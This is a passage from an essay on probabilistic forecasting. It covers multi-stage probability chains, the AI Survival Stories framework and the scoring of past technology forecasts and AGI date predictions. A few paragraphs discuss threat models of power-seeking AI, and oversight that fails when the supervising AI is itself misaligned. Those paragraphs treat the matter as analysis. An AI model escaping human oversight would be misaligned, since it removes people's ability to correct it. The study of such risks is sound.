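Yudkowsky identifies three errors. People fail to imagine how much they would have learned by the time the earlier stages had succeeded, so the probabilities they give later stages are not properly conditional. They overlook other routes to the result. Silver's sixth stage was a fight at the party convention, but Trump won enough delegates beforehand that there was no fight. People also avoid probabilities close to 100%, so a sceptic can lower the total just by adding stages. The market's 74% implied something like 80% for one of the remaining stages and 90% for the other, and someone who has read about overconfidence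 might hesitate to give either number.

Silver's chain can be worked out with and without dependence between the stages. If the stages are independent and each has a 50% chance, Trump's chance of passing all six is

0.5^6 = 1.6%

Now suppose, using invented figures, that Trump's support is either deep or shallow, with equal probability. If it is deep, he passes each stage with a probability of 80%, and if it is shallow, with a probability of 20%. Any single stage considered alone still has a 50% chance. But the same hidden fact affects all six, so the chance of passing them all is

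0.5 × 0.8^6 + 0.5 × 0.2^6 = 13%

The dependence makes the result eight times more likely. The chain rule gives the same answer if the forecaster updates after each stage. Passing the first stage is evidence of deep support, which raises the chance of passing the second to 68%. The next four probabilities are 76%, 79%, 80% and 80%, and the product of all six is again 13%.

After four successes, the chance of passing the last two stages is 64%, close to the market odds. Even if the forecaster had given deep support only a 10% chance in August 2015, the total would have risen from 2.6%, close to Silver's figure, to 62% by March. Silver's 2% may therefore have been a sensible forecast. His mistake, if he made one, was to imply that Trump's chance at each later stage would stay at 50% however many he had passed.

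Dependence between steps can also lower the product of their probabilities. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that as machines come close to replacing human workers, governments will become more likely to regulate them and rival countries more likely to start a war. Success at the technical steps would then make it harder to avoid regulation and war, and a forecaster who used today's risk of war would overestimate the overall probability.

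Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should forecast this way. The blogger Jeff Kaufman had broken down the chance that cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work, and Yudkowsky called his estimate an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case of the fallacy. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman accepts that people can misuse the method but defends it. He has a good case, because the chain rule is a theorem, and a result that really needs ten unlikely things is unlikely. The three errors Yudkowsky identifies concern the numbers people put in and the routes they leave out.

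Carlsmith had read this criticism, so he restated his argument with fewer premises, and also as a series of reasons why things might go well, to see whether his numbers stayed consistent. He admitted that this helped only a little, since he was by then used to thinking in six steps. He also pointed out that a shorter argument can introduce its own bias by hiding how many things must be true. He accepted that power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if some of his premises were false. For instance, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. The product of his probabilities is therefore a lower bound on that risk, and he would have added a percentage point or two to allow for these other routes.

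### Safeguards that fail together

A chain can also consist of protections that must all fail before a disaster happens. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) describes four ways humanity might survive the next few thousand years of AI. Scientific barriers could stop anyone from building extremely powerful systems, or humanity could ban the research. If such systems arrive anyway, their goals might not lead them to destroy us ("alignment") or, failing that, people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones ("oversight"). AI destroys humanity only if all four fail, where "destroy" includes a drastic fall in population and a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices.

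Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, observes that this reverses the usual starting point. Most writers assume humanity will survive and ask what might destroy it, but here survival needs explaining. This changes who has to supply the arguments, but the calculation still uses the chain rule. If each of the four protections has a 50% chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5^4, or 6.25%.

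Modest disagreements about each protection again lead to enormous disagreements about the total risk. The risk is 0.01% if every stage has a 90% chance of success, and 66% if every stage has a 10% chance. Cappelen and colleagues think nobody can justify the more hopeful numbers. They point out that even someone who is 80% confident that extremely powerful AI will never exist needs to be at least 75% confident in alignment and oversight to keep the risk below 5%.

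They say at one point that the difficulties facing the four protections are independent of each other. Later they concede that those facing alignment and oversight overlap, because an AI in conflict with humanity would be both badly aligned and hard to control. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, tries to work out how much such overlaps matter. He notes that people would probably use AI to supervise AI, which works only if the supervising AI is itself aligned. He divides oversight into methods that depend on alignment and methods that don't, and treats the two as equally likely to be what makes oversight work. If alignment has failed, only the second kind can help, so the chance that oversight works falls from 50% to 25%. The chance of destruction becomes

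0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9.4%

That is 50% more than 6.25%, although Grossi describes it as an increase of roughly 33%. He then adds a third kind of oversight, which depends on a successful ban. Once both the ban and alignment have failed, only one of the three kinds remains, and the risk rises to 10.4%.

The direction of this change is more convincing than its size. Cappelen and colleagues had already defined their 50% as the chance of success after the earlier protections fail, so Grossi is disputing the number, not the formula, as he recognises. His replacement number depends on how he divides oversight into kinds. If he had listed ten equally likely kinds, only one of which depended on alignment, the risk would have been 6.9%. He admits that his starting principle, which gives equal probability to options one cannot tell apart, is controversial.

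Grossi's other examples of dependence do not fit into a list of protections. A failed attempt to ban AI research could do harm by weakening another protection, if funding for safety work dried up in the meantime and a powerful system arrived while methods of control were out of date. He sees a parallel in nuclear power, where accidents discouraged the development of new reactors and left the world relying on older, less safe designs.

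The list of four protections may also be incomplete. Grossi considers adding a fifth category for survival by some unknown means. If it has a 50% chance of working, the risk halves to 3.1%, and if it contains four separate possibilities with a 50% chance each, the risk falls to 0.4%. He concludes that nobody has a sensible basis for choosing a number.

In their reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues accept that their method gives an upper bound on the risk because it omits some stories, and they add a fifth in which well-behaved AI systems restrain the dangerous ones. But they doubt that the overestimate is large. They compare their list to the reasons a friend might miss a party, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter, where someone who has listed the obvious reasons will rarely be surprised by another. This comparison is too generous to their list, because people know from experience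 why guests miss parties, but nobody has yet seen how a society survives extremely powerful AI.

If the individual probabilities are right, Carlsmith's estimate of the risk is probably too low, because his method leaves out some routes to disaster. The estimate from the survival stories is probably too high, because they leave out some routes to safety. The two estimates can't simply serve as the ends of a range, however, because they cover different periods and different kinds of catastrophe.

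### When the argument itself is wrong

Even a carefully conditioned product assumes that the forecaster has understood the problem. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, call attention to the chance that she hasn't. They were writing about physics experiments that some people feared might destroy the Earth. A safety report may put the chance of this at one in a billion, but it can only give the probability on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Write X for the event and S for the soundness of the argument. The formula used earlier for Szilard's chain reaction then gives

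P(X) = P(S) × P(X|S) + P(not S) × P(X|not S)

Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it does. The second term is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's own figure, so the report's figure hardly affects the total.

The chance that a scientific argument is flawed is probably at least one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Yet physicists have quoted much smaller risks. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the particle physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of probabilities below 10^−40. The chance of a mistake in the reasoning behind such a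 number must be far greater than the number itself.

An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years from the rate at which it loses heat. His theory was inadequate because nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which supplies extra heat. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 knew the relevant physics, but their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. They expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. Errors of calculation are more ordinary. One check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found that about 11% of the statistical results were wrong, mostly through rounding and copying. If calculation errors are independent of the rest, the chance that an argument is sound is

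P(S) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculations correct)

The more steps an argument has, the more likely it is to contain an error. A safety analysis for an American particle collider took about 30 steps to show that the risk of one kind of disaster was below 2 in a billion a year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%. The collider had been running for five years when two researchers found a flaw. The analysis had relied on the Earth's survival so far, but people can only make that observation on a planet that has survived. The corrected estimate was still extremely low, so the flaw did not make the conclusion false.

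A second argument can reduce the uncertainty if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. A later study of whether Europe's Large Hadron Collider could produce dangerous black holes gave three arguments, each of which would matter only if the previous ones failed. If each has a 5% chance of being unsound, and the flaws are independent, the chance that all three fail is 1 in 8,000. But if there is a 1% chance that they share a mistaken assumption, the chance that all three fail is at least 1%, and adding similar arguments can't reduce it below that.

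Doubts about an argument affect extreme probabilities most. If an argument gives 10%, a small chance that it is wrong makes almost no difference. Doubt weakens an argument that something is nearly certain in the same way as an argument that it is nearly impossible, because almost any alternative estimate would be less extreme. Ord and colleagues note that their own reasoning may be flawed. Even someone who gave that reasoning only a 10% chance of being right should raise the one-in-a-billion estimate to about one in ten million.

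To use the formula, a forecaster also needs P(X|not S), the probability she would give if she could no longer rely on the argument. For a collider this is mostly guesswork, but for a technology she can fall back on a base rate. Suppose she thinks there is a one in five chance that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's analysis is unsound, perhaps because the brain needs far less computation than they estimate. If it is unsound, she returns to Davidson's prior. With a first-year chance of 1/300, this gives about 5.2% for AGI in the 20 years from 2023. Her overall probability is

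0.8 × 0.4% + 0.2 × 5.2% = 1.4%

That is more than three times their figure, and about three-quarters of it comes from the base rate.

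## How past technology forecasts turned out

The one-in-five chance of an unsound analysis in the last calculation was an assumption. Forecasters could choose such numbers better if they knew how often earlier technology forecasts had come true, and whether the more accurate ones were based on trends or mechanisms. People have published technology forecasts for more than a century, but few wrote forecasts that others could score.

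Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, tried to learn from past forecasts made at least ten years ahead. His employer, Open Philanthropy, wanted to know how far to rely on such forecasts when making grants. Most arguments he had seen for or against long-range forecasting relied on anecdotes about a few successes or failures. He found several systematic evaluations and commissioned another, but concluded that he could learn little from them.

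### Why old forecasts are hard to score

Many old forecasts are too vague to score accurately. One from 1964 predicted "reliable" weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988 but gave no standard for reliability. Another predicted a central data store with "wide access" by 1991. The decade in which the internet met that description depends on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

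Precise forecasts can also be hard to grade. A 1980 forecast put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion, so some graders would count the forecast as right and others as wrong. Another 1980 forecast was that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000. The researchers who checked it found two sources, but neither had a figure for 2000, and it was unclear what counted as a city.

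Few forecasters said how confident they were, which makes their records hard to judge. Someone who is right half the time has done well if she claimed 50% confidence and badly if she claimed 90%. The difficulty of the questions also matters, because anyone can get a perfect record by predicting the obvious. A grader can allow for this by comparing the forecasts with those of a simple rule, such as continuing the previous trend, but old collections of forecasts rarely include the data needed to do so. Fye and colleagues concluded in 2013 that long-term forecasts had done worse than random guesses, but Muehlhauser did not find their model of a random guess convincing.

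He also doubts that the forecasters had much reason to try. As far as he could tell, nobody involved in even the most prominent long-range studies ever went back to check them.

### Three science-fiction writers

Collections of famous predictions suffer from survivorship bias, since people remember forecasters who got something important right and forget the rest. For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky tried to avoid this by choosing people who were famous for something other than forecasting. He had heard of the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction, looked up who they were, and asked the consultancy Arb Research to score the predictions in the non-fiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein.

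Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction and scored hundreds of predictions. Most had no clear date, so Arb usually gave them the average horizon of the same writer's dated predictions. These are the results for predictions at least 30 years ahead:

| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Share correct, leaving out the ambiguous | Share correct, counting them as misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
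| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would use telephone screens to study documents and read passages from books, and that only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke wrote in 1949 that robot explorers would be all over Mars by about 1983. Some of Heinlein's successes were predictions that something impossible, such as time travel, would not happen.

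Arb also graded each prediction's difficulty. Grades 1 and 2 covered general knowledge or expert consensus, and grade 3 covered speculation in line with a trend. Grade 4 was for predictions that went beyond the trend or were oddly detailed, and grade 5 was for those with no trend to go on. Excluding ambiguous cases, 146 of the 327 predictions in grades 1 to 3 came true (45%), as did 25 of the 62 in grades 4 and 5 (40%). Asimov and Clarke did slightly better on the harder predictions than on the easier ones, while Heinlein got one right out of 17.

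Predictions that departed from the trend did about as well as those that followed it, except for Heinlein's. This is weak evidence about methods, because the grades describe how a prediction compared with the trend, and nobody recorded how the writer arrived at it. The scorers also knew what had happened since, which can make a now-common invention seem to have been obvious to predict. Clarke's prediction that communications satellites would let people work from Tahiti as easily as from London dropped from the "difficult" group to grade 3 during a rescoring, though Karnofsky thought it deserved the higher grade.

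He calls the overall record "fine". He argues that Asimov and the others were mostly guessing off the cuff, whereas people have spent thousands of hours on forecasts of transformative AI, so those forecasts should be at least as good. Even a 50% hit rate would justify taking them seriously.

It is hard to generalize from these hit rates to forecasts about AI. About 44% of the three writers' predictions came true, but most concerned a single device or a stage in space exploration, and a transformation of the whole economy is a much larger claim. To work out how much Asimov's endorsement should raise anyone's confidence in a prediction, one would also need to know how often similar predictions come true when people without his insight make them. Karnofsky acknowledges that there is no clear benchmark and asks readers to judge the predictions for themselves.

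### Kurzweil, Kahn and Wiener

Kurzweil's predictions are more useful for comparing methods because he explained how he made them. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he extended the exponential trends in computing and described what life would be like in 2009, 2019 and later. Armstrong and colleagues divided the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers to grade them, counting a statement as true if it was true by 2011. The volunteers made 531 assessments, of which 27% were "true", 15% "weakly true", 14% "weakly false", 32% "false" and 11% unclassifiable.

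One review that Kurzweil himself commissioned found 102 of 108 predictions correct (94%), and another found 127 of 147 correct (86%). The volunteers' figures also have a weakness, because one person graded all 172 statements and so contributed almost a third of the assessments.

Armstrong and colleagues considered 42% impressive for such specific predictions, and took it as support for Kurzweil's model of continuing exponential growth. They had less confidence in his judgment, because he counted nearly all his predictions as successes, which left him little chance to learn from his mistakes. His predictions for 2019 did much worse. According to Karnofsky, a later assessment rated 52% of them false, and those rated false or weakly false outnumbered the others by almost three to one.

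Computing did keep improving, but Kurzweil's forecasts also depended on guesses about what people would do with the extra computing power, and when. In other fields, he extended trends that were weaker than he thought. In a 2001 essay, he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and would be rising by more than a year every year within ten years. The actual increase at the time was about 0.3 years per year worldwide and 0.2 in the United States, and the acceleration he predicted did not happen.

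In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. For a 2002 paper, Richard Albright had a panel of technologists judge the list, and they rated about 45% of the forecasts accurate. They rated about 80% accurate in computing and communications, but less than half in every other field. Albright attributed the difference to steady exponential improvement in the components that computers and communications rely on.

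Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, re-examined the list. Karnofsky reports that Muehlhauser took "very likely" to mean 90–95% confidence and concluded that Kahn and Wiener had been grossly overconfident. Karnofsky himself thinks forecasters can often make interesting predictions that have a 40–50% chance of coming true, and that they look foolish mainly because they claim much higher confidence. Both can be right, because if Kahn and Wiener had given each innovation a 45% chance, the same list would have been well calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities would have matched how often the events occurred.

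### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

The best-known collection of AI forecasts contains 257 predictions published since 1950, of which 95 give a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint of a range or the year to which a forecaster assigned a 50% chance. Some forecasters dated only a weaker AI or a superintelligent one. Armstrong and Sotala left those dates unchanged because the two kinds were about equally common.

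The predicted dates for AI varied widely, and gaps of 50 years between forecasters were common. More than a third of the dates fell between 15 and 25 years after the prediction. Fifteen predictions had already failed, mostly ones from before the 1990s, and their dates also tended to be about 20 years away. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those had dates within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

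A spreadsheet mistake led Armstrong and Sotala to report that experts and non-experts gave almost identical forecasts, which suggested that expertise was worthless here. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the public data had no column for whether someone was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how people reached their predictions, and treated the entry "expert authority" as meaning that the forecaster was an expert. Kurzweil, Good, Moravec and two others therefore appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error.

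Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them. The groups were small, but they differed noticeably:

| Forecasters | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

People who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it, so AGI researchers' optimism may have led them to the field rather than resulted from what they learned there. People who volunteer a date in public may also be unusually optimistic. In a survey of computer scientists that Donald Michie published in 1973, most respondents did not expect human-level AI by 2014, and they were right. The database counts the entire survey as one prediction.

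The 15 failures are weaker evidence than they seem, because until someone builds human-level AI, every prediction whose date has passed must have been too early, however well the forecaster reasoned. Predictions that are too late cannot be identified as errors until human-level AI exists. A list of expired dates would therefore look just as bad if human-level AI were a year away as it would if human-level AI were impossible.

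Repeating a forecast of "20 years" is not necessarily foolish either. If the chance of success is 3.4% every year, the median wait remains 20 years however long success has already taken. Under Davidson's method, the expected wait should have grown as the failures accumulated, but the repetition alone does not show that the original estimate was unreasonable.

### The Dartmouth proposal and Dreyfus

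In 1955 the mathematician John McCarthy and three colleagues proposed the summer workshop at Dartmouth College that gave AI its name. They thought that ten people working for two months could make a significant advance on at least one of several problems, including getting machines to use language, form concepts and improve themselves. They started from the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it.

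Armstrong and colleagues think a careful reader in 1955 would have found the Dartmouth proposal more credible than almost any other forecast about AI. Claude Shannon, who had founded information theory, and Nathaniel Rochester, who had designed IBM's 701 computer, were among its authors. The group broke the problem into parts, pointed to earlier successes and discussed several of the difficulties, but they were badly wrong about how hard the work would be.

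They seem to have relied on an unstated comparison with their own past projects. They had often built a simple model of a complicated problem and improved it until it was useful, and intelligence looked like another such problem. Things any child can do, such as following a conversation, proved much harder for computers than calculations that had once required highly skilled people. Computers could already do those calculations, so it was natural to expect the opposite. The proposal also assumed that the brain wastes most of its processing, since the IBM 701, a computer of the time, had only about nine kilobytes of memory.

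In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no background in computing, wrote *Alchemy and AI* for RAND, comparing AI researchers to alchemists and predicting that their optimism would fade. Part of his argument was inductive. He said AI projects tended to start with an early success, which led to grand claims, then unexpected difficulties, then disappointment. He also explained why the difficulties would come. People resolve ambiguous sentences from context and recognise objects through processes they are not aware of, and he thought the programs of the time had nothing comparable.

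Dreyfus was often right, and Armstrong and colleagues stress that it was often for the right reasons. A plausible explanation is that McCarthy and the rest of the Dartmouth group were experts on computers, but their forecast depended on how complicated ordinary human thought is, which Dreyfus had considered more carefully. Experts judge well when they can practise on similar tasks and quickly find out whether they were right, and the Dartmouth group had this kind of experience only with computers.

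He then took both arguments too far, suggesting that digital computers might be near the limit of their abilities and that truly intelligent machines would need a different kind of device. Digital computers have since beaten the best human chess players and learned to handle ambiguous language. The cycle of success and disappointment he described was a good guide to the next few years, but it was no reason to think the pattern would continue forever. The mechanism he proposed applied to the programs he had seen, and he did not foresee that researchers would develop new methods.

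Few people in 1965 had good grounds for believing Dreyfus over the experts. He was an outsider who was rude about the field, and Armstrong and colleagues warn that outsiders who contradict specialists are usually wrong. They conclude only that AI researchers should have admitted he might have a point and watched to see whether the cycle continued.

### Tetlock's experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of the problems with old collections of forecasts by writing the questions himself. In his project *Expert Political Judgment*, experts gave probabilities for events with a fixed list of possible outcomes, such as whether a country's borders would expand, contract or stay the same. He could then compare the experts with random guessing, which is right a third of the time when there are three outcomes. He found no area in which they clearly beat crude rules, such as assuming that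 the latest change would continue.

Tetlock's next large study, the Good Judgment Project, found that some people forecast consistently well. These people, whom he calls superforecasters, typically start with a base rate and then adjust it for the details of the case. Brief training that included looking for comparable past cases also made volunteers somewhat more accurate. The training covered other habits too, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from using base rates.

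Most questions in the Good Judgment Project looked one to six months ahead. Tetlock's earlier project asked about periods of up to 25 years, but most of the forecasts grouped as "long-term" in his 2005 results covered three to five years. People often cite that project as proof that experts do no better than chance beyond five years. Muehlhauser found that accuracy had declined towards chance, but by less than he had expected from this claim.

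One of Tetlock's measures, the calibration score, averages the squared gaps between the probabilities people stated and how often the events occurred. A score of 0.01 therefore means a typical gap of 10 percentage points, and 0.04 means 20. The score doesn't measure how well someone knows which events will happen. Someone who gives every coin toss a 50% chance of heads has a perfect score, so Tetlock also measured how well the experts distinguished events that happened from events that didn't.

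In 2023 Tetlock and colleagues published results for the longer periods, including some forecasts 25 years ahead. They had chosen questions about things that change slowly. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting border changes. Long-range forecasting is therefore possible on some questions, but it is hard to tell from these results which ones.

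These studies may be a poor guide to technology several decades away. Tetlock asked about elections, growth rates and military spending, for which a forecaster can look up what happened in dozens of countries. There is no comparable record for human-level AI. On the other hand, elections may be unusually hard to predict because power changes hands so often, whereas the cost of a technology can fall at a steady rate for decades. Muehlhauser was unsure whether the questions he cared about were easier or harder than Tetlock's.

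### The mathematics olympiad

In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and AI specialists for the chance that an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school pupils, by 2025. The superforecasters said 2.3% and the AI specialists 8.6%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both achieved gold-medal scores.

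The specialists gave the outcome 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, so anyone who had considered the two groups equally reliable on this question should now favour the specialists by 3.7 to 1. A single result cannot show that the superforecasters' 2.3% was unreasonable, since events with that probability happen about once in 43 tries. But both groups also underestimated progress on several AI benchmarks in forecasts that came due around the same time, which makes bad luck a less convincing explanation.

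The institute has since set up a panel of experts who regularly forecast AI. In 2026 it reported that recent benchmark results suggested the panel's median expert was substantially underestimating progress. The Dartmouth group had overestimated it, so AI experts' forecasts, like those based on cost trends, have erred in both directions.

Forecasters have become better at keeping records. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has published 78 predictions since 2018. Its authors have graded 69 of them and publicly explained each verdict. They report one score that counts only full successes and another that gives half credit for partial ones, such as predicting the right event on the wrong scale. They grade their own predictions, as Kurzweil did, but anyone can check and dispute the grades. The nine predictions in the 2026 edition cover only the next twelve months, so this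 record will be of limited help in judging longer-range forecasts.

### Which method did better?

The evidence is clearest for trends in measured quantities. Simple extrapolation rules matched or beat Tetlock's experts, and statistical models beat specialists at forecasting energy costs. In both cases the method was on record before anyone knew the outcome. Albright's explanation of why computing forecasts succeeded also favours trends, but he proposed it afterwards, and Kahn and Wiener may have relied on other things as well.

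Trends were less reliable for predicting how people would use the technology. Kurzweil needed further assumptions to predict daily life in 2019 from faster chips, and most of those predictions were false. On the mathematics olympiad, forecasters with an excellent record on short-term political questions, where starting from base rates had served them well, gave too little weight to how fast AI was changing. It isn't known how much they relied on base rates for that forecast.

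Conditional arguments have almost no measured track record. People who compile past forecasts look for statements with dates, which conditionals often lack, and a conditional can't be graded if its condition is never met. Graders can sometimes extract a prediction from an argument. In a 1980 paper, Searle complained that programs of the time manipulated labels such as "red" and "block" without understanding them. Armstrong and colleagues turned this into a forecast that research of this kind would not succeed, and counted it as correct. But they chose the wording more than 30 years later, when they already knew that most of the field had moved on.

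Comparing the accuracy of the 95 AI dates by forecasting method would reveal little about the methods. The spreadsheet behind the dates records whether each prediction used a causal model, a trend, an outside view or plain judgment, but later readers assigned these labels from what the forecasters happened to write. Grace suspects that whether someone mentions their reasons on a given occasion is fairly random. Kurzweil's date, for example, hardly depended on whether he brought up hardware trends that day.

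The record of past forecasts can still improve on the guess of one in five. Suppose a forecaster expects confident analyses such as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's to fail about 55% of the time, as Kahn and Wiener's "very likely" innovations did. If she keeps the same fallback of 5.2%, her probability of AGI by 2043 rises from 1.4% to 3.0%. The comparison is loose, because Kahn and Wiener predicted that innovations would happen, while Allyn-Feuer and Sanders predict that AGI won't arrive by 2043. The 5.2% also depends on the choice of reference class, and none of these collections contains enough transformative technologies to test that choice.

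## Novelty: when neither method has much to go on

Some writers think forecasters can learn almost nothing about a truly new technology from past records or from reasoning about mechanisms. How far that is true depends on what is new about it.

### Degrees of novelty

Some technologies simply reach a new value on a familiar scale. The Burj Khalifa in Dubai was about 30 years ahead of the trend in the height of freestanding structures, according to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), but its engineers faced the same problems of weight and wind as earlier builders.

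Other technologies are new kinds of things made of known parts. The internet did something no earlier network had done, but it was built from computers and communication lines, which already had records of improvement.

Novelty is most radical when a new process starts producing the results that a trend measures. For about a thousand years, all explosives released chemical energy, and their power rose from half to twice that of the same weight of TNT. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, according to *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020). Nobody could have worked out from the record of chemical explosives how much energy a uranium nucleus holds.

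People disagree about how to classify even nuclear weapons. They packed far more energy into each kilogram, but AI Impacts found no clear evidence that they made explosions cheaper. Judged by cost, they might simply continue the earlier trend. In the LessWrong discussion *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, one commenter thinks physics alone doesn't explain the suddenness of nuclear weapons, because learning to produce uranium and plutonium in quantity was also part of the progress. Another objects to explaining away historic jumps by choosing whichever measure and period fit the explanation.

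Machine intelligence is even harder to classify. It runs on ordinary computer chips, and the rating of the best chess program rose without a large jump from 1984 to 2018, so AI looks like a new thing made of known parts. But if Good was right that machines could take over the design of better machines, AI would also be a new process. Progress in AI has so far come mainly from human researchers, so its record could be a poor guide to what happens once machines do the research. A forecaster therefore can't judge how new AI is without assuming an answer to the question she is studying.

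### Why a past pattern supports a prediction

In 1739 the philosopher David Hume asked what entitles anyone to expect the future to resemble the past. Henderson reconstructs his argument in *The Problem of Induction*. Someone who has always found bread nourishing expects the next loaf to nourish her, so she assumes that cases she hasn't observed will resemble those she has. She can't prove this by pure reasoning, because she can suppose without contradiction that nature will change course. She can't prove it from experience either. The assumption has worked so far, but that is a reason to keep relying on it only if the future resembles the past, which is what she set out to prove. Hume thought that people make such predictions out of habit and that no argument supports them.

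Hume's problem affects every prediction from experience equally, so it gives no reason to trust one trend more than another. Forecasters still have to choose between patterns, and Goodman (1983) showed in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* how little the data alone can help. "Regularities are where you find them," he wrote, "and you can find them anywhere." He called an emerald "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain date, or if it is blue and not examined by then. Until that date, every emerald found to be green is also grue. If all emeralds are green, the next one first examined after the date will be green, but if all emeralds are grue, it will be blue.

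The same can be done with any trend. "Solar panels get 10% cheaper every year" and "solar panels get 10% cheaper every year until 2030, then stop" fit the past equally well. Goodman thought people are right to prefer "green" because they have long used that word to describe and predict the world. This is little help to forecasters of new technology, who often have to use measures as recent as METR's time horizon, which have little such history.

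Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, looks for the answer in facts about the subject instead. He compares two arguments. Some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples do. Some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples do. The arguments have the same form, but the first is so safe that chemistry textbooks rely on it, while the second is weak, because samples of an element generally have the same physical properties and "wax" refers to various mixtures. The rule for elements still has exceptions, such as sulphur, which has several forms with different melting points.

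Norton thinks every good induction depends on some background fact of this kind. In his words, "All induction is local." He argues that no universal rule could take the place of these facts, because a rule broad enough to cover every subject would be too vague to apply. But the background facts need support from other inductions, which depend on further facts, and so on. Norton replies that scientists follow such chains all the time and that nobody has shown that the chains end badly. He leaves open how they end, so this is at best a partial answer to Hume.

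The theory is useful to forecasters in practice. It is very hard to say how reliable extrapolation is in general, but a forecaster can investigate why a particular price has been falling. The trend is only as good a guide as her reasons for thinking those causes will persist.

The history of superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance below a certain temperature, shows what can happen when a background fact fails. The highest known temperature for superconductivity had been rising by about 0.4 kelvin a year, and physicists thought the accepted theory ruled out anything above about 30 K. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that worked at around 30 K, and the next year a related one worked above 90 K, about 140 years ahead of the trend. Both the trend and the supposed limit had depended on the materials physicists knew about, so checking one against the other would have given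 false reassurance.

The first intercontinental missile also broke sharply with a trend, but a forecaster could have predicted it. Aeroplanes had been the fastest way to carry a bomb across the Atlantic, at 288 knots in 1945. The missile that the Soviet Union tested in 1957 flew at about 10,000 knots, some 500 years ahead of the trend. Grace points out that a missile without power for most of its flight has to travel at roughly 7,000 knots to get that far. If rockets were gaining speed faster than aeroplanes, anyone following both could have expected the transatlantic record to jump once a rocket had the range. That forecaster would have needed to know some physics and to follow the progress of the missile's parts as well as the record of crossings.

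### How often trends jump

AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in 38 measures of technological progress, including ship size, bridge spans and the intensity of artificial light. It measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a measure has been rising by 2 units a year and then rises from 600 to 800 in five years. It has made 100 years of progress in five, so the jump is 95 years. The researchers also judged whether each jump was a clear departure from the trend, since many old records are patchy.

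| | At least 10 years | At least 100 years | At least 100 years and clearly off the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps | 88 | 39 | 14 |
| Events that caused them | 63 | 29 | 10 |
| Measures with at least one, out of 38 | 20 | 15 | 12 |

The ten events in the last column include an Egyptian pyramid, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables and nuclear weapons, which were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per weight of explosive. The 12 measures make up 32% of the sample, but the researchers treat this as a loose upper limit because they had chosen measures they thought likely to jump. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate count on LessWrong, found a "big" jump in 12 of 50 technologies. Its author supposes that only a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would make the share 8%.

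These shares cover long histories, but forecasters usually want to know about the next decade or two. On average, a measure had 0.001 large, clear jumps a year, which implies about a 2% chance of one over 20 years. The figure for a modern technology may be higher, because most of the jumps came after 1800, although better records could partly explain that.

Changes of pace were more common. Fifteen of the 38 trends sped up or slowed down sharply at least once, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that someone should check. If it is correct, a forecaster who sees a jump should take seriously the possibility that progress will continue at a new rate. Farmer and Lafond's formula doesn't allow for this, because it assumes the drift stays the same.

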